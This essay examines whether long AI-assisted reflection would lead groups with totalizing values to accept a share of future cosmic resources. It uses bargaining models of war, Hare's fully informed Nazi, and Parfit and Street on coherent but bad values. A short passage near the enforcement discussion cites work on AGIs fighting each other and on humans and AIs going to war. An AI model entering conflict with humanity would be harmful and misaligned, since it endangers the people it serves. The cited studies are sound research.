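# Whether idealized reflection would make totalizing value systems accept a share

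## What totalizing value systems and idealized reflection are

A totalizing value system is a set of values whose holders want all available resources, or all of society, arranged according to it. Some religious and political movements fit this description, as do some moral philosophies that are not usually considered dangerous. Such systems matter to people who think about the long-term future because advanced AI could make far more resources available than anyone controls today, perhaps including the matter and energy of other galaxies, and someone will have to decide how to divide them.

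In the simplest version of that decision, two groups are about to divide the resources. One would be content with a part, but the other wants everything. A mediator suggests that both groups first spend a long time learning, arguing and thinking, with help from AI, and divide the resources afterwards. This is a good idea if reflection will make the group that wants everything more willing to share. If reflection will leave that group more certain and with more arguments for its position, the delay achieves nothing. Which outcome to expect depends on exactly what the group wants and on what "reflection" means.

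### Three kinds of totalizing view

"Wanting everything" covers at least three attitudes, and they come apart as soon as someone offers half.

People with an exclusivist view consider what rivals do with their own share bad in itself. If a movement's members believe that worshipping the wrong god is an abomination wherever it happens, they will still be troubled by temples in the other half of the universe after being given half for themselves. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long essay posted on the forum LessWrong, calls such preferences "fussy", meaning that people who hold them condemn most of the ways the world could be. Its extreme example is Nazism, which required the elimination of the Jews, so no division of territory could have satisfied both sides. Fussy preferences can extend even to children's cartoons. In the early 1990s, a strict Islamic study group in Saudi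 Arabia, some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda, banned watching the Smurfs. People with objections this broad will also object to much of what free people would do with a galaxy.

On a maximizing view, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last (value is linear in resources), and there is no hostility to rivals as such. The standard example is a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and for whom the billionth galaxy of happy minds counts as much as the first. Ordinary selfish wants are not linear, and the LessWrong essay's guess is that most people would be quite happy with a galaxy or two. But linear wants need not be moral. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the hypothetical examples of people who want ever more galaxies as collector's items or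 shrines to their own image.

On an all-or-nothing view, anything short of total victory achieves little or nothing. For example, believers in a prophecy that paradise begins on the day the last unbeliever submits would not expect it to begin when 99 percent of humanity has converted.

Suppose controlling everything has a value of 100 for each group, and each is offered half. The utilitarian gets 50. The believers in the prophecy get roughly 0. The movement that abhors false worship gets perhaps 50 from its own half, minus however bad its members find the false worship in the other half, so its total could easily fall below zero. Someone with ordinary, quickly satisfied wants gets about 99. Real movements mix these attitudes, often without noticing.

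Totalizing value systems overlap heavily with fanaticism, but the two are not the same. The LessWrong essay defines ideological fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, gives a similar list (unwavering commitment, rigid certainty, readiness to impose costs on oneself and others) but does not include hatred. One of his model cases is Thomas Müntzer, a preacher who placed his own inspiration above scripture, helped lead the German Peasants' War of 1524–1525, and was tortured and executed for it. People have also long used the word to attack their opponents. Martin Luther applied it to rebels he wanted killed, and in the nineteenth century it was used against both abolitionists and their opponents.

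A person can hold totalizing values without being a fanatic, as with the utilitarian above, who hates nobody. The LessWrong essay mentions a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who has the usual Nazi aims but isn't absolutely certain of them and so might still change his mind. This distinction matters because certainty affects whether someone will reflect at all, while the content of their values determines how much a share is worth to them.

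Decision theorists use "fanaticism" in a different sense, to mean preferring a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a certain and substantial good, however small the chance gets. Someone who gives up a certain cure for a thousand patients for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some unimaginably large population is a fanatic in this sense, even if they have a gentle temperament.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, hold the ideological kind of totalizing values, using survey support for ideological violence as a proxy. The estimate is very rough, because it depends heavily on where one draws the line and because people say things to pollsters that they would never act on. Still, it suggests that the group that wants everything is not just hypothetical.

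### Idealized reflection

Idealized reflection is the process of reaching the values one would hold with fuller information, better reasoning and ample time. Each of the three addresses a different failing. A man who wants a minority expelled because he believes its members poison wells lacks information. A woman who believes both that nobody can force a conscience and that the state should jail heretics may never have compared the two beliefs, and better reasoning would make her do so. Time matters because some considerations take longer to absorb than a life allows, and because people learn some things only by living through them. Advanced AI could increase all three enormously. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different place.

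Philosophers often add further traits. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, points out that our moral judgments seem to go wrong when we have false beliefs, lack crucial information, favour ourselves or contradict ourselves, and that theorists therefore tend to describe the ideal judge as well informed, consistent, impartial and empathetic. The last two traits bias the result much more than the others. If the procedure stipulates that a believer is impartial and empathetic, he has stopped favouring his own side before he reflects, so his tolerance afterwards is little evidence that reflection produces tolerance. If it gives him only information, reasoning and time, he may or may not become tolerant.

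In actual reflection, a person does the reasoning and can stop halfway, refuse to start, or fall under the influence of a clever adviser. Extrapolation is a prediction, by an AI or a theorist, of where that person's idealized reflection would end, and the person doesn't go through the process. The results can differ greatly. Forethought asks the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A long process of reflection may lead from his beliefs to that conclusion, but he would not complete it in an afternoon, and if someone simply told him the conclusion, he would have no reason to recognise it as his own.

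Constrained reflection keeps certain starting commitments off limits, such as a scripture, a cause or the interests of one nation. For example, a theologian might be willing to revise any reading of a scripture but never question its authority. Forethought compares this to how politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, then ask them how to carry it out but not whether it is mistaken. Forethought also suspects that most people today, if offered open-ended moral reflection, would find the idea senseless, assume their views would survive it, or see their idealized self as alien and unwelcome. This is a hunch without survey evidence, but it would be surprising if it were far off.

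The idea of consulting an idealized judge is much older than AI. David Hume and Adam Smith had versions of it, and Roderick Firth gave it a modern form in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), where what is right depends on how a fully informed, disinterested and dispassionate observer would react. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later applied the idea to a single person's good. On their views, roughly, what is good for you is what you would want, or would want your actual self to want, if you knew everything relevant. Firth's observer sets one standard for everybody, but the later theories give each person a separate idealized self, and these selves may disagree. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments against each other until they fit. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions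 about value, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and argues that no single theory can do justice to both. For a zealot, the more idealization changes what moves him, the more it can correct him but the less claim his idealized self has to speak for him. Most of these philosophers treated the ideal self as a standard that nobody had to compute. Under AI proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a machine would work out what people would want if they knew and reflected more, and then act on it.

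### Would reflection moderate or harden?

There is a decent case that idealized reflection would moderate totalizing value systems. Intolerant creeds rely heavily on factual claims, such as that one race is biologically inferior, that a hidden enemy causes every misfortune, or that the outcome of history is already decided. Many such claims are false, and a fully informed person would know it. Forethought accepts that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, may differ only about what legalizing it would lead to. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from what Forethought calls "transparent" errors of reasoning, which people recognise in themselves once someone points them out. AI ought to be good at correcting both kinds of error. A long tradition in philosophy also treats fanaticism as a fault in thinking,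 and if it is one, good thinking should correct it. John Locke's fanatic is beyond the reach of argument, and Richard Hare's is unwilling or unable to think critically.

Katsafanas reports that philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism starts with faulty thinking or with some underlying psychological condition. He argues that fanatics have a fragile sense of self, which they can maintain only by clinging to values they treat as sacred and fusing their identity with a group that seems to protect those values. If he is right, their closed-mindedness is mostly a symptom of this fragility, so correcting their facts won't remove their need for the creed, and they will look for better facts to defend it.

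Forethought is not convinced that history favours the optimists, even though prevailing values in much of the world have moved towards tolerance and democracy over the last few centuries. One of its examples is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation on the subject after intense pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their values did change, but it would be odd to credit reflection for the change.

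There is also reason to expect that reflection would not moderate a totalizing value system. A person can learn from facts how to get what he wants and whether it exists, but it is far less clear that he can learn from them what to want. Requiring his values to be consistent doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a believer thinks that heresy damns souls forever, but gets on well with the heretics next door. Reflection will lead him to notice the tension. He might give up the doctrine, but he might equally decide that his friendliness was a lazy habit and shun his neighbours. In the second case, reflection would make his view more consistent and make him harder to live beside.

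Forethought adds that reflection involves many choices, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles and how far to move from one's starting point. Nothing outside the person settles these choices unless there is some objectively correct way to reflect. People who make them differently could end up far apart even if they begin close together. Forethought even considers it plausible that AI-assisted reflection would make linear, resource-hungry values more common, in which case reflection would create new maximizers as well as failing to change existing ones.

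Whether idealized reflection would lead intolerant people to converge depends partly on whether there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually find. If there are, intolerant people could converge on them, though they might still see the truth and decline to act on it. If there are not, it is hard to say why they would converge. It also depends on whether people would revise their commitments in response to evidence. In World Values Survey figures cited by *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, 30 percent of Americans say they would stick with their religious beliefs where science conflicts with them, and over 90 percent of respondents in Pakistan agree that religion is always right in such conflicts. These answers reflect how people feel now about revising their beliefs, which is weak evidence of what they would believe after a thousand years of thought. The same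 essay concedes that most people's idealized selves might well care more about truth.

The remaining disagreement is about how much particular creeds depend on false claims. Nazism depends on them heavily. Classical utilitarians are the most courteous of the groups considered, but their view depends very little on false claims, so reflection may change it the least.

### Changing one's values and accepting a share

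Even if reflection changes nobody's mind, a division might still be possible, because accepting a share only means agreeing to hold part of the resources and leave rivals undisturbed in theirs. People can do that from principle or from calculation, without changing their beliefs. Forethought describes a settlement in which a majority with common-sense values turns the Milky Way into its idea of utopia and a utilitarian minority takes all the other galaxies we can reach. Each side gets nearly everything it wanted without adopting the other's values. Whether a group would take such a deal depends on how much it values the share compared with its chance of winning everything by fighting and what it would lose in the fight.

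David Althaus, in an online discussion of fanaticism, distinguishes change from trade when he warns of locked-in disagreements "with potentially no room for change, trade, or compromise". A creed can rule out change but still allow trade. A comment under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want to rule but don't want to make anyone suffer, and who would in principle be open to both reflection and bargaining.

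People's values can also become more alike without making it any easier to divide resources between them. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob agree that worship matters most and disagree only about which deity deserves it, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, even though Claudia's values seem much stranger to her, because no single act of worship can serve both deities. Similarly, if long reflection removes an exclusivist's hatred but leaves him a maximizer, he will no longer mind what his rivals do with their galaxies, but he may still want those galaxies for his own purposes.

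## When a totalizing value system would accept a share

If two groups claim the same resources and neither will ever change its mind about what the resources are for, an inequality gives the smallest share that a totalizing claimant would accept rather than try to seize everything by force.

The inequality comes from a standard model of why countries go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two sides bargaining over $100. Either side can fight for the money instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side ($50 on average, minus the $20). Neither will accept less than $30, but both would rather have any split from $31 to $69 than fight. The range exists because a deal lets the two sides divide the $40 that fighting would waste. Fearon wanted to explain why wars happen at all when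 such bargains are available.

Fearon had ordinary states in mind. A state that wants a province doesn't usually mind that its neighbour has provinces too, but an exclusivist would.

### A claimant who hates what its rival does

A claimant and its rival divide resources that total 1. The claimant gets a share s and the rival gets the remaining 1 − s. The claimant values each unit it holds at 1 and counts each unit the rival holds as a harm of size d. If d is 0, the claimant doesn't care what the rival does with its share. For a religious claimant, a d of 1 means that a temple to the wrong god is as bad as a temple to the right one is good, and a d of 9 means that it is nine times as bad. If the claimant fights, it wins everything with probability p and otherwise loses everything to the rival. Fighting also reduces the value of the outcome to the claimant by c, whether it wins or loses.

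To this claimant, a share s is worth

s − d(1 − s)

and fighting is worth

p − d(1 − p) − c

because it has a chance p of getting everything (worth 1) and a chance 1 − p of watching the rival get everything (worth −d). It accepts the share when the first expression is at least as large as the second. Adding d to both sides gives s(1 + d) ≥ p(1 + d) − c, and dividing by 1 + d gives

s ≥ p − c/(1 + d).

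With Fearon's numbers (p = 0.5 and c = 0.2), the smallest acceptable share is 0.30 when d is 0, 0.40 when d is 1 and 0.48 when d is 9. A tolerant rival with the same odds and costs needs 0.30 for itself, so it will concede up to 0.70, and a deal is possible in all three cases. If both sides are hostile enough to have a d of 9, each needs 0.48, and a deal is still possible, but only if the claimant's share is between 0.48 and 0.52.

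A claimant with this much hatred would still accept less than half, because hatred makes losing a fight worse as well as sharing. At a share of 0.48, its situation is worth −4.2, which is far worse to it than a world with no resources, but that option isn't available. If it fights, it has an even chance of ending up with the wrong temples everywhere, and the value of fighting is also −4.2. As d grows, c matters less, so the smallest acceptable share rises toward p but never passes it. A c of 0.2 is a good reason to avoid a fight when the stakes are 1, but a weak one when the stakes are 10.

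The acceptable share also depends on the claimant's power, but not on the merits of its claim. If the hostile claimant had only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would accept 8 percent of the resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies Fearon's argument to groups competing to shape the long-term future. He concedes that such compromises amount to "might makes right", which he dislikes but considers unavoidable.

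### How value grows with resources

So far, each additional unit has been worth the same amount to the claimant. If d is 0 again, so that there is no hostility, but the value of each additional unit can vary, fighting is still worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 because it ends with everything or nothing. The claimant accepts any share worth at least 0.30 to it.

| How value grows with the share | Value of half | Smallest acceptable share | Deal with a tolerant, linear rival? |
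|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.71 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Square | 0.25 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Fourth power | 0.06 | 0.74 | No |
| All or nothing | 0 | None | No |

Square-root returns describe people who can satisfy their most important wants with few resources. Tomasik's example is a group of deep ecologists who care more about big, majestic animals than about termites, so they can save what matters most to them with part of the resources. They would accept a 9 percent share. The claimant with fourth-power returns needs 74 percent, but its rival will concede only 70 percent. Someone with an all-or-nothing view rejects every partial share.

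Tomasik also gives the example of someone who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the reachable universe would make a brain with only a quarter of the value, so this person would prefer an even chance of all the matter to a guaranteed half. If fighting lowers the expected value by 0.2, they would still refuse half, because half is worth 0.25 and fighting is worth 0.30, but they would accept 0.55 of the matter. This works only because their rival would accept the remaining 0.45. Two claimants with squared returns would each need 0.55, or 1.10 in total, which is more than all the matter available.

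Fearon rules such cases out by assuming that both sides would rather have half than gamble on all or nothing. He compares a leader who prefers the gamble to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets until he has lost his state. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception. Tomasik also thinks that agents with increasing returns are rare. They may be right about heads of state and people who want large brains, but this is less clear for movements with a prophecy to fulfil, where the last few unbelievers can matter more than all the others together.

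On these numbers, whether a claimant accepts a share depends more on how value grows with the size of the share than on how much the claimant hates its rival. A claimant that considers its rival's temples nine times as bad as its own are good will accept a share of 0.48, while a believer in an all-or-nothing prophecy will refuse a share of 0.99 even with no hatred of its rival.

Some exclusivists are also in the believer's position. In the formula with d, the offence is proportional to what the rival holds, so half as many false temples are half as bad. Suppose instead that the claimant is offended that the rival exists anywhere, and that this is a harm of 1 whether the rival has a galaxy or a village. Making the rival smaller then gains the claimant only the extra resources. With the same odds and costs, the claimant would need a share of 0.80, which is more than its rival would concede.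 Nazi aims towards the Jews had roughly this form.

### Drawing lots for the whole

Fearon discusses a related obstacle, that some disputes have only a few possible outcomes. Two princes can't both sit on one throne. If no available outcome gives each side at least what it expects from fighting, they may rationally fight. He doubts that this explains many wars, because the parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia dons apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families. He accepts that politics often obstructs such arrangements. A dispute over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian war, and he supposes nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate.

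Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility never rules out a bargain. A war over something indivisible is already a lottery, in which each side has some chance of getting the thing and the fighting harms both. Drawing lots with the same odds would give each side the same chance without that harm.

Lotteries improve the prospects for agreement in the bottom two rows of the table. An even lottery is worth 0.5 to the claimant, and a fight is worth 0.30. Because a lottery ends in everything or nothing, it doesn't matter how much the claimant would value a partial share. It should accept any lottery that gives it at least a 30 percent chance, and a tolerant rival should offer it up to 70 percent. For a hostile claimant, the earlier formula still applies, with the chance of winning the draw in place of the share. So even believers in an all-or-nothing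 prophecy should prefer a coin toss for the whole world to a war with even odds, because the war would also be a gamble and would cause bloodshed.

A lottery needs much stronger enforcement than a division does. The loser of the toss has nothing, and fighting is still worth 0.30 to it, so it will fight unless something stops it. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't then go to court. A claimant who holds half the resources has 0.5 and would expect only 0.30 from a fight, so it has no reason to start one while the odds stay the same.

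Some people would refuse both a border and a lottery. A man who thinks God gave his people the land may regard drawing lots for it as blasphemy. If he thinks negotiating with the enemy is treason, he will object to a lottery for the same reason he objected to a border. Better odds won't persuade him, because he objects to making the agreement.

### What these results assume

The calculations assume that both sides keep their agreements. Powell shows how a deal can fail when they might not, even if both sides know everything and would prefer peace. Suppose the claimant has a 50 percent chance of winning today, but its rival is growing stronger and that chance will soon fall to 5 percent. A tolerant rival will then expect 0.75 from a fight, so it will leave the claimant at most 0.25, whatever it promised earlier. Fighting today is worth 0.30 to the claimant. If the period before the shift doesn't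 count for much, the claimant will attack now, although a lasting division would have been better for both.

Groups that hate each other can still find a division that both prefer to war, but a small change in their relative strength will undo it. If both have a d of 9, the odds only have to move by more than 4 percentage points. Between tolerant claimants, they have to move by more than 40.

Forethought expects that superintelligence could allow "iron-clad contracts". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two ways that artificial general intelligences (AIs with broadly human abilities or better) could secure an agreement. They could let each other inspect copies of themselves until each was satisfied about the other's commitments, or they could build a successor whose goal was to carry out the treaty. The paper adds that such AIs might still fight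 because of early strategic pressures. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AIs, argues that failures of information and commitment would be especially likely between them. So it would be unwise to treat enforcement as solved. But it is reasonable to assume perfect enforcement when the question is about values, because better contracts can't help two groups that would reject a division even if it were perfectly enforced.

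A second assumption is that c stays at 0.2 however much the claimant hates its rival. Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of what the sides could win, so the same number of deaths makes c smaller in a quarrel over a continent than in one over a small island. For a maximizer who wants every reachable galaxy, c might be close to zero even if the war ruined the Earth.

The assumption is reasonable if the cost consists of the claimant's own dead. It fails if the cost consists of damage to the resources, because a claimant who hates the rival's temples will be glad to see them destroyed. In Powell's version of the model, fighting destroys a fraction of the territory's value. If that fraction is 40 percent and there is no other cost, a tolerant claimant still needs 0.30. A claimant with a d of 9 now needs 0.66, because even if it loses the war, the rival will have less to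 misuse. A tolerant rival would accept the remaining 0.34. Two claimants who both have a d of 9 would each need 0.66, so no division could satisfy both.

Drawing lots doesn't help these two either, because they prefer the destruction. In this version, the range closes once d is above 1 for both sides, because each would then rather see the resources destroyed than shared. The claim that hostility narrows the range without closing it therefore holds only when a hater would regret the costs of war. Only some of the costs of a real war are of this kind.

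### What reflection could change

Even if the actual odds and costs of a fight stay the same, reflection could make a claimant more willing to share by changing its hostility to what rivals hold (d), how value grows with resources for it, its beliefs about its chance of winning (p) and the cost of fighting (c), or its willingness to bargain at all. Someone who asks whether reflection moderates a totalizing view may have any of these four changes in mind, and we can infer little about the others from one of them.

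Changes in hostility and in returns can also have opposite effects on the smallest acceptable share. If reflection lowers a claimant's d from 9 to 0, its smallest acceptable share falls from 0.48 to 0.30. If reflection also convinces a person with square-root returns that every further galaxy matters as much as the first, that person's smallest acceptable share rises from 0.09 to 0.30. Both are then pure maximizers. These figures assume a plain split and leave out any gains the two might make by trading things they value differently.

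A change in beliefs about who would win can make a deal possible without any change of values. If two tolerant claimants each think they have an 80 percent chance of victory, each expects 0.60 from a fight. Together they demand 1.20, which is more than there is to divide. If both then learn that the odds are even, each will accept 0.30, and any division that gives each side between 0.30 and 0.70 becomes possible. Fearon gives an extreme example of the initial overconfidence, in which both sides are certain of winning and each holds out for $80 of the $100.

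The more two claimants hate each other, the less they can overestimate their chances of winning and still reach a deal. Two tolerant claimants can each believe they have a 70 percent chance and still agree on an even split. If both have a d of 9, each can overestimate its chance by only 2 percentage points. If each believes its chance is 53 percent, each needs a share of at least 0.51, so no split satisfies both. Correcting mistakes about relative strength therefore matters most between claimants who hate each other, but they are also the least likely to believe the correction.

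There is reason to expect idealized reflection to help here if it includes full information. Fearon cites John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its likelihood. If that is right, fully informed claimants would agree about who would win, however much they disagreed about religion. But the information they need includes military secrets, which each side has a reason to lie about because looking stronger gets it a better offer. Neither side could discover the other's secrets through private thought, even over many years.

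Better information can also make a fight more likely. Powell points out that Britain began the 1930s unsure of Hitler's ambitions and made concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. As Britain learned more, it became confident that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to concede, and it fought. Claimants can also learn how much they would lose by fighting. If an AI adviser shows two tolerant claimants how to fight with a tenth of the expected losses, the smallest share that each will accept rises from 0.30 to 0.48, the same as for claimants with a d of 9. By contrast, a movement that stops believing that death in battle leads straight to paradise learns that it would lose more by fighting than it thought.

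Willingness to bargain can be a matter of degree. Suppose that signing any agreement with the enemy makes a tolerant claimant worse off by an amount b, through shame or lost standing with God. The claimant then needs a share of 0.30 + b, which is more than a tolerant rival will give if b is above 0.4. For someone who regards all bargaining as betrayal, b has, in effect, no upper limit. Raising the offer may not help, and Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise. To change this person's answer, reflection would have to convince him that accepting half is not a betrayal of the other half. Until it does, he may agree that a division would protect more of what he loves than a war would, and still refuse to sign.

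## Richard Hare's fully informed fanatic

Someone who refuses to bargain at all may be thinking badly. Richard Hare (1919–2002), an Oxford moral philosopher, wanted to know whether this is always the reason. He hoped to show that people who reason carefully about morality will reach much the same conclusions. The hardest case for him was a Nazi who still holds Nazi views after reasoning carefully.

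### The test in *Freedom and Reason*

Hare's test depends on what people commit themselves to when they use the word "ought". He held that if I say someone ought to do a thing, I am telling them, and anyone else in a relevantly similar situation, to do it, regardless of who is in which role. His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, was a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B just says "I'll have A locked up", there may be nothing to say to him. But if B says that he ought to have A locked up, he has to accept that C ought to do the same to him, and he probably won't.

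The test has three steps. B turns his judgment into a rule for everybody. He finds out what would happen if people followed it, including what prison is like. Then he imagines himself in each position and asks whether he can still want people to follow the rule. It doesn't matter whether B owes anyone money, because the rule also covers the hypothetical case in which he does.

Hare (1963) tried this kind of argument on a fascist in *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*. The philosopher Cassam retells the exchange in *Fanaticism*. A liberal asks a Nazi whether he would still want all Jews exterminated if he discovered that he was a Jew himself. The fanatical Nazi replies that he would then deserve to be killed too.

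The Nazi has now passed the test, since he has applied his rule to everyone, and he can know all the facts and picture his own death as vividly as possible without contradicting himself. Hare explained this by distinguishing interests from ideals. A person's interests are what he wants, or what he needs to get it. To have an ideal is to think some kind of thing supremely good, as the Nazis thought of a certain kind of society. The test moves B because his rule would harm his own interests if it were applied to him. The Nazi thinks his ideal society should exist whether or not anybody wants it, even if he stops wanting it himself. Threatening his interests, even in imagination, therefore gives him no reason to give up the ideal. Hare even conceded that such a man might claim to be morally superior to opponents who drop their principles when those principles conflict with their interests.

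The test is more effective against nationalists than against fanatics. Hare distinguished the two in a 1966 lecture in New Zealand, according to the newspaper report *Ideas Endangering Peace*. A nationalist thinks it right to pursue his own country's interests with complete disregard for those of other countries. He would hardly accept the same treatment from a neighbour, so he has to find some difference between the countries that justifies treating them differently, and Hare thought the differences nationalists pick are often trivial. By this test, someone who wants the galaxies for his own nation has a weaker position than someone who wants them for God.

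Hare thought that true fanatics were few. This is plausible, since most people who supported the Nazis presumably believed false things about Jews, had never imagined being one, or would have balked at their own execution. If so, reflection would moderate most members of such a movement and leave a hard core. But Hare was guessing about psychology, and we can't work out the size of the core by logic. It might be large in a movement that recruits martyrs, because such a movement selects for willingness to die for the cause.

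Hare had some experience of the limits of argument. The Japanese army captured him at Singapore in 1942 and put him to work on the railway from Siam into Burma. In an unpublished paper from 1949–50, he imagined himself as an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to work. He could show the commander exactly what each choice would cause, but after that, he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose".

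### The revision in *Moral Thinking*

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to deal with the fanatic more thoroughly. He distinguished two levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have learned and feel strongly about, such as a ban on lying. At the critical level, they check those principles against the facts and everyone's preferences. Hare called an ideal critical thinker an archangel.

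Many fanatics will not or cannot think critically, and they treat an intuitive principle as final. Hare wrote that "one may be fanatical about moral opinions even when they are sound ones". These people are no great problem for his theory, because they never carry out the reasoning he recommends. Idealized reflection would, by definition, get them to do so.

Hare also had to answer the person who has done the critical thinking and kept his view anyway. He argued that an ideal is just a preference about how the world should be. In moral reasoning, it counts according to how strong it is and how many people share it, like any other preference. When the Nazi imagines being each of his victims, he has to give that victim's wish to live the same weight as if it were his own. He can then endorse the extermination only if his desire for it outweighs all the victims' combined desires. Hare thought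 it very unlikely that any human being wants anything that much, but he accepted that, under his theory, someone who did would be right.

The same goes for B and his debtor. Perhaps B would rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently, but he has much more likely underestimated how much he would mind prison.

If this argument worked, it would turn the Nazi into a utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible, weighted by strength, whoever has them. It would not make him a liberal who thinks that people should pursue their own ideals and leave others to theirs. He would no longer want to kill anyone, but because his new view is a maximizing one, he would still have an opinion about how people should use every galaxy. He would accept a share only if doing so best satisfied everyone's preferences overall.

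### Does the revised argument work?

The argument requires the Nazi to treat a preference he imagines having as if he had it. Hare defended this by appealing to the meaning of the word "I". He argued that anyone who supposes "I am Napoleon" already partly takes Napoleon's side and, other things being equal, wants him to get what he wants within the supposition. But someone can imagine being Napoleon well enough to feel torn about Waterloo without giving Napoleon's wish for victory exactly the weight Napoleon gave it.

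A man can know that if he were a heroin addict, he would want heroin more than anything. He can picture the craving accurately and still hope that nobody would give him any. The Nazi can say something similar: "If I were a Jew I would want to live, and I should not get what I would want." This is monstrous, but it isn't a failure of imagination. Hare could reply that the addict's craving counts for something but is outweighed by his other interests. The Nazi would first have to accept that way of counting, which he disputes.

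The fanatic can also object to Hare's treatment of ideals. In 1963, Hare described the fanatic as someone who thinks that his ideal should exist even if nobody wants it, himself included. In 1981, Hare asked the same person to weigh the ideal by how much people want it. To the fanatic, this will look like a change of subject, since he never claimed that the extermination was right because he wanted it badly.

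If he gives way on both points and agrees to add up everyone's preferences, he still has to decide which ones to include. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 900 believers each want the dissenters' chapel closed, with a strength of 1, and 100 dissenters each want to keep worshipping there, with a strength of 20. The totals are 900 and 2,000, so the chapel stays open. In a second town, with 960 believers and 40 dissenters who feel just as strongly, the totals are 960 and 800, so the chapel closes. The result changes because the minority is smaller. Nobody in the second town has made an error of fact or logic, and no believer there feels more strongly than those in the first.

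Philosophers call the believers' wish to close the chapel an external preference, because it concerns other people's lives and not their own. It is also the hostility, d, in the earlier bargaining formula. If such preferences count, a congregation can strengthen its case for closing the chapel by hating it more. If they don't count, the chapel stays open in both towns, but only because we have assumed that what people do in their own chapel is nobody else's business, which is the liberal conclusion the argument was meant to establish. Hare leaned towards counting every preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to see how his theory could justify leaving out external ones.

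Measuring the strength of preferences is also difficult. Hare wrote that fully representing another person's situation requires feeling their preferences as intensely as they do. But people don't feel many of their strong preferences most of the time. Few people are conscious of wanting to stay alive on an ordinary afternoon, while a zealot may feel his loathing of the chapel every time he walks past it. If the test measures the strength of a preference by how intensely it is felt, it will favour the zealot.

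Finally, Hare admitted that anyone can escape the whole argument by declining to make moral judgments. For example, B can put A in prison without claiming that he ought to.

The revised argument therefore does not prove that a consistent Nazi must change his mind. It succeeds only if reflection includes a commitment to weigh everyone's preferences equally, and a zealot who makes that commitment has already given up most of his zealotry. The 1963 version better shows what information and reasoning can do by themselves. In that version, the Nazi knows the facts, is consistent and has a vivid imagination, yet he can remain a Nazi. Because this is a thought experiment, it shows only that such a person is possible.

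### Would everyone end up agreeing?

Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, thought a person can be consistent and still be badly wrong about what matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pains on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt, and he hasn't contradicted himself. Parfit thought the man was still ignoring an obvious reason, and would have said the same about Hare's Nazi.

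But if there are truths about reasons, and people can recognise them, it would be strange for careful thinkers to disagree about them forever. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit accepted this and predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood and reflected on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences.

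The weak point in Parfit's prediction is its condition about distorting influences. Suppose a zealot reflects for ten thousand years and remains a zealot. Parfit could say that something must have distorted his thinking. Unless we can detect the distortion without relying on our dislike of the result, no outcome could count against the prediction. Some distortions, such as fear or self-interest, are easy to identify independently. But Hare's Nazi is willing to die for his conclusion, so ordinary self-interest doesn't explain why he holds it.

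In a 1999 essay, "Morality as Consistency in Living", the American philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a purer case: an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor who wants other people to suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs and no conflicting aims, so more information would only make him better at causing suffering.

Sharon Street discusses both characters in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values and the facts, so a truly coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. Most readers find this hard to accept, and Street argues that it seems absurd largely because a one-line description leads us to picture an ordinary man with an odd quirk. A being whose whole psychology fitted such an aim would be very unlike any human we have met, and she thinks that once we imagine one in full, it is less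 obvious that he is making a mistake.

If Street is right, reflection can leave the values of some possible minds unchanged, but real zealots have other attitudes that can conflict with their creed. They love their children, enjoy music and resent being bullied. Parfit and Street could agree on this, but they differ over whether anything guarantees that zealots' love for their children will prevail over the creed.

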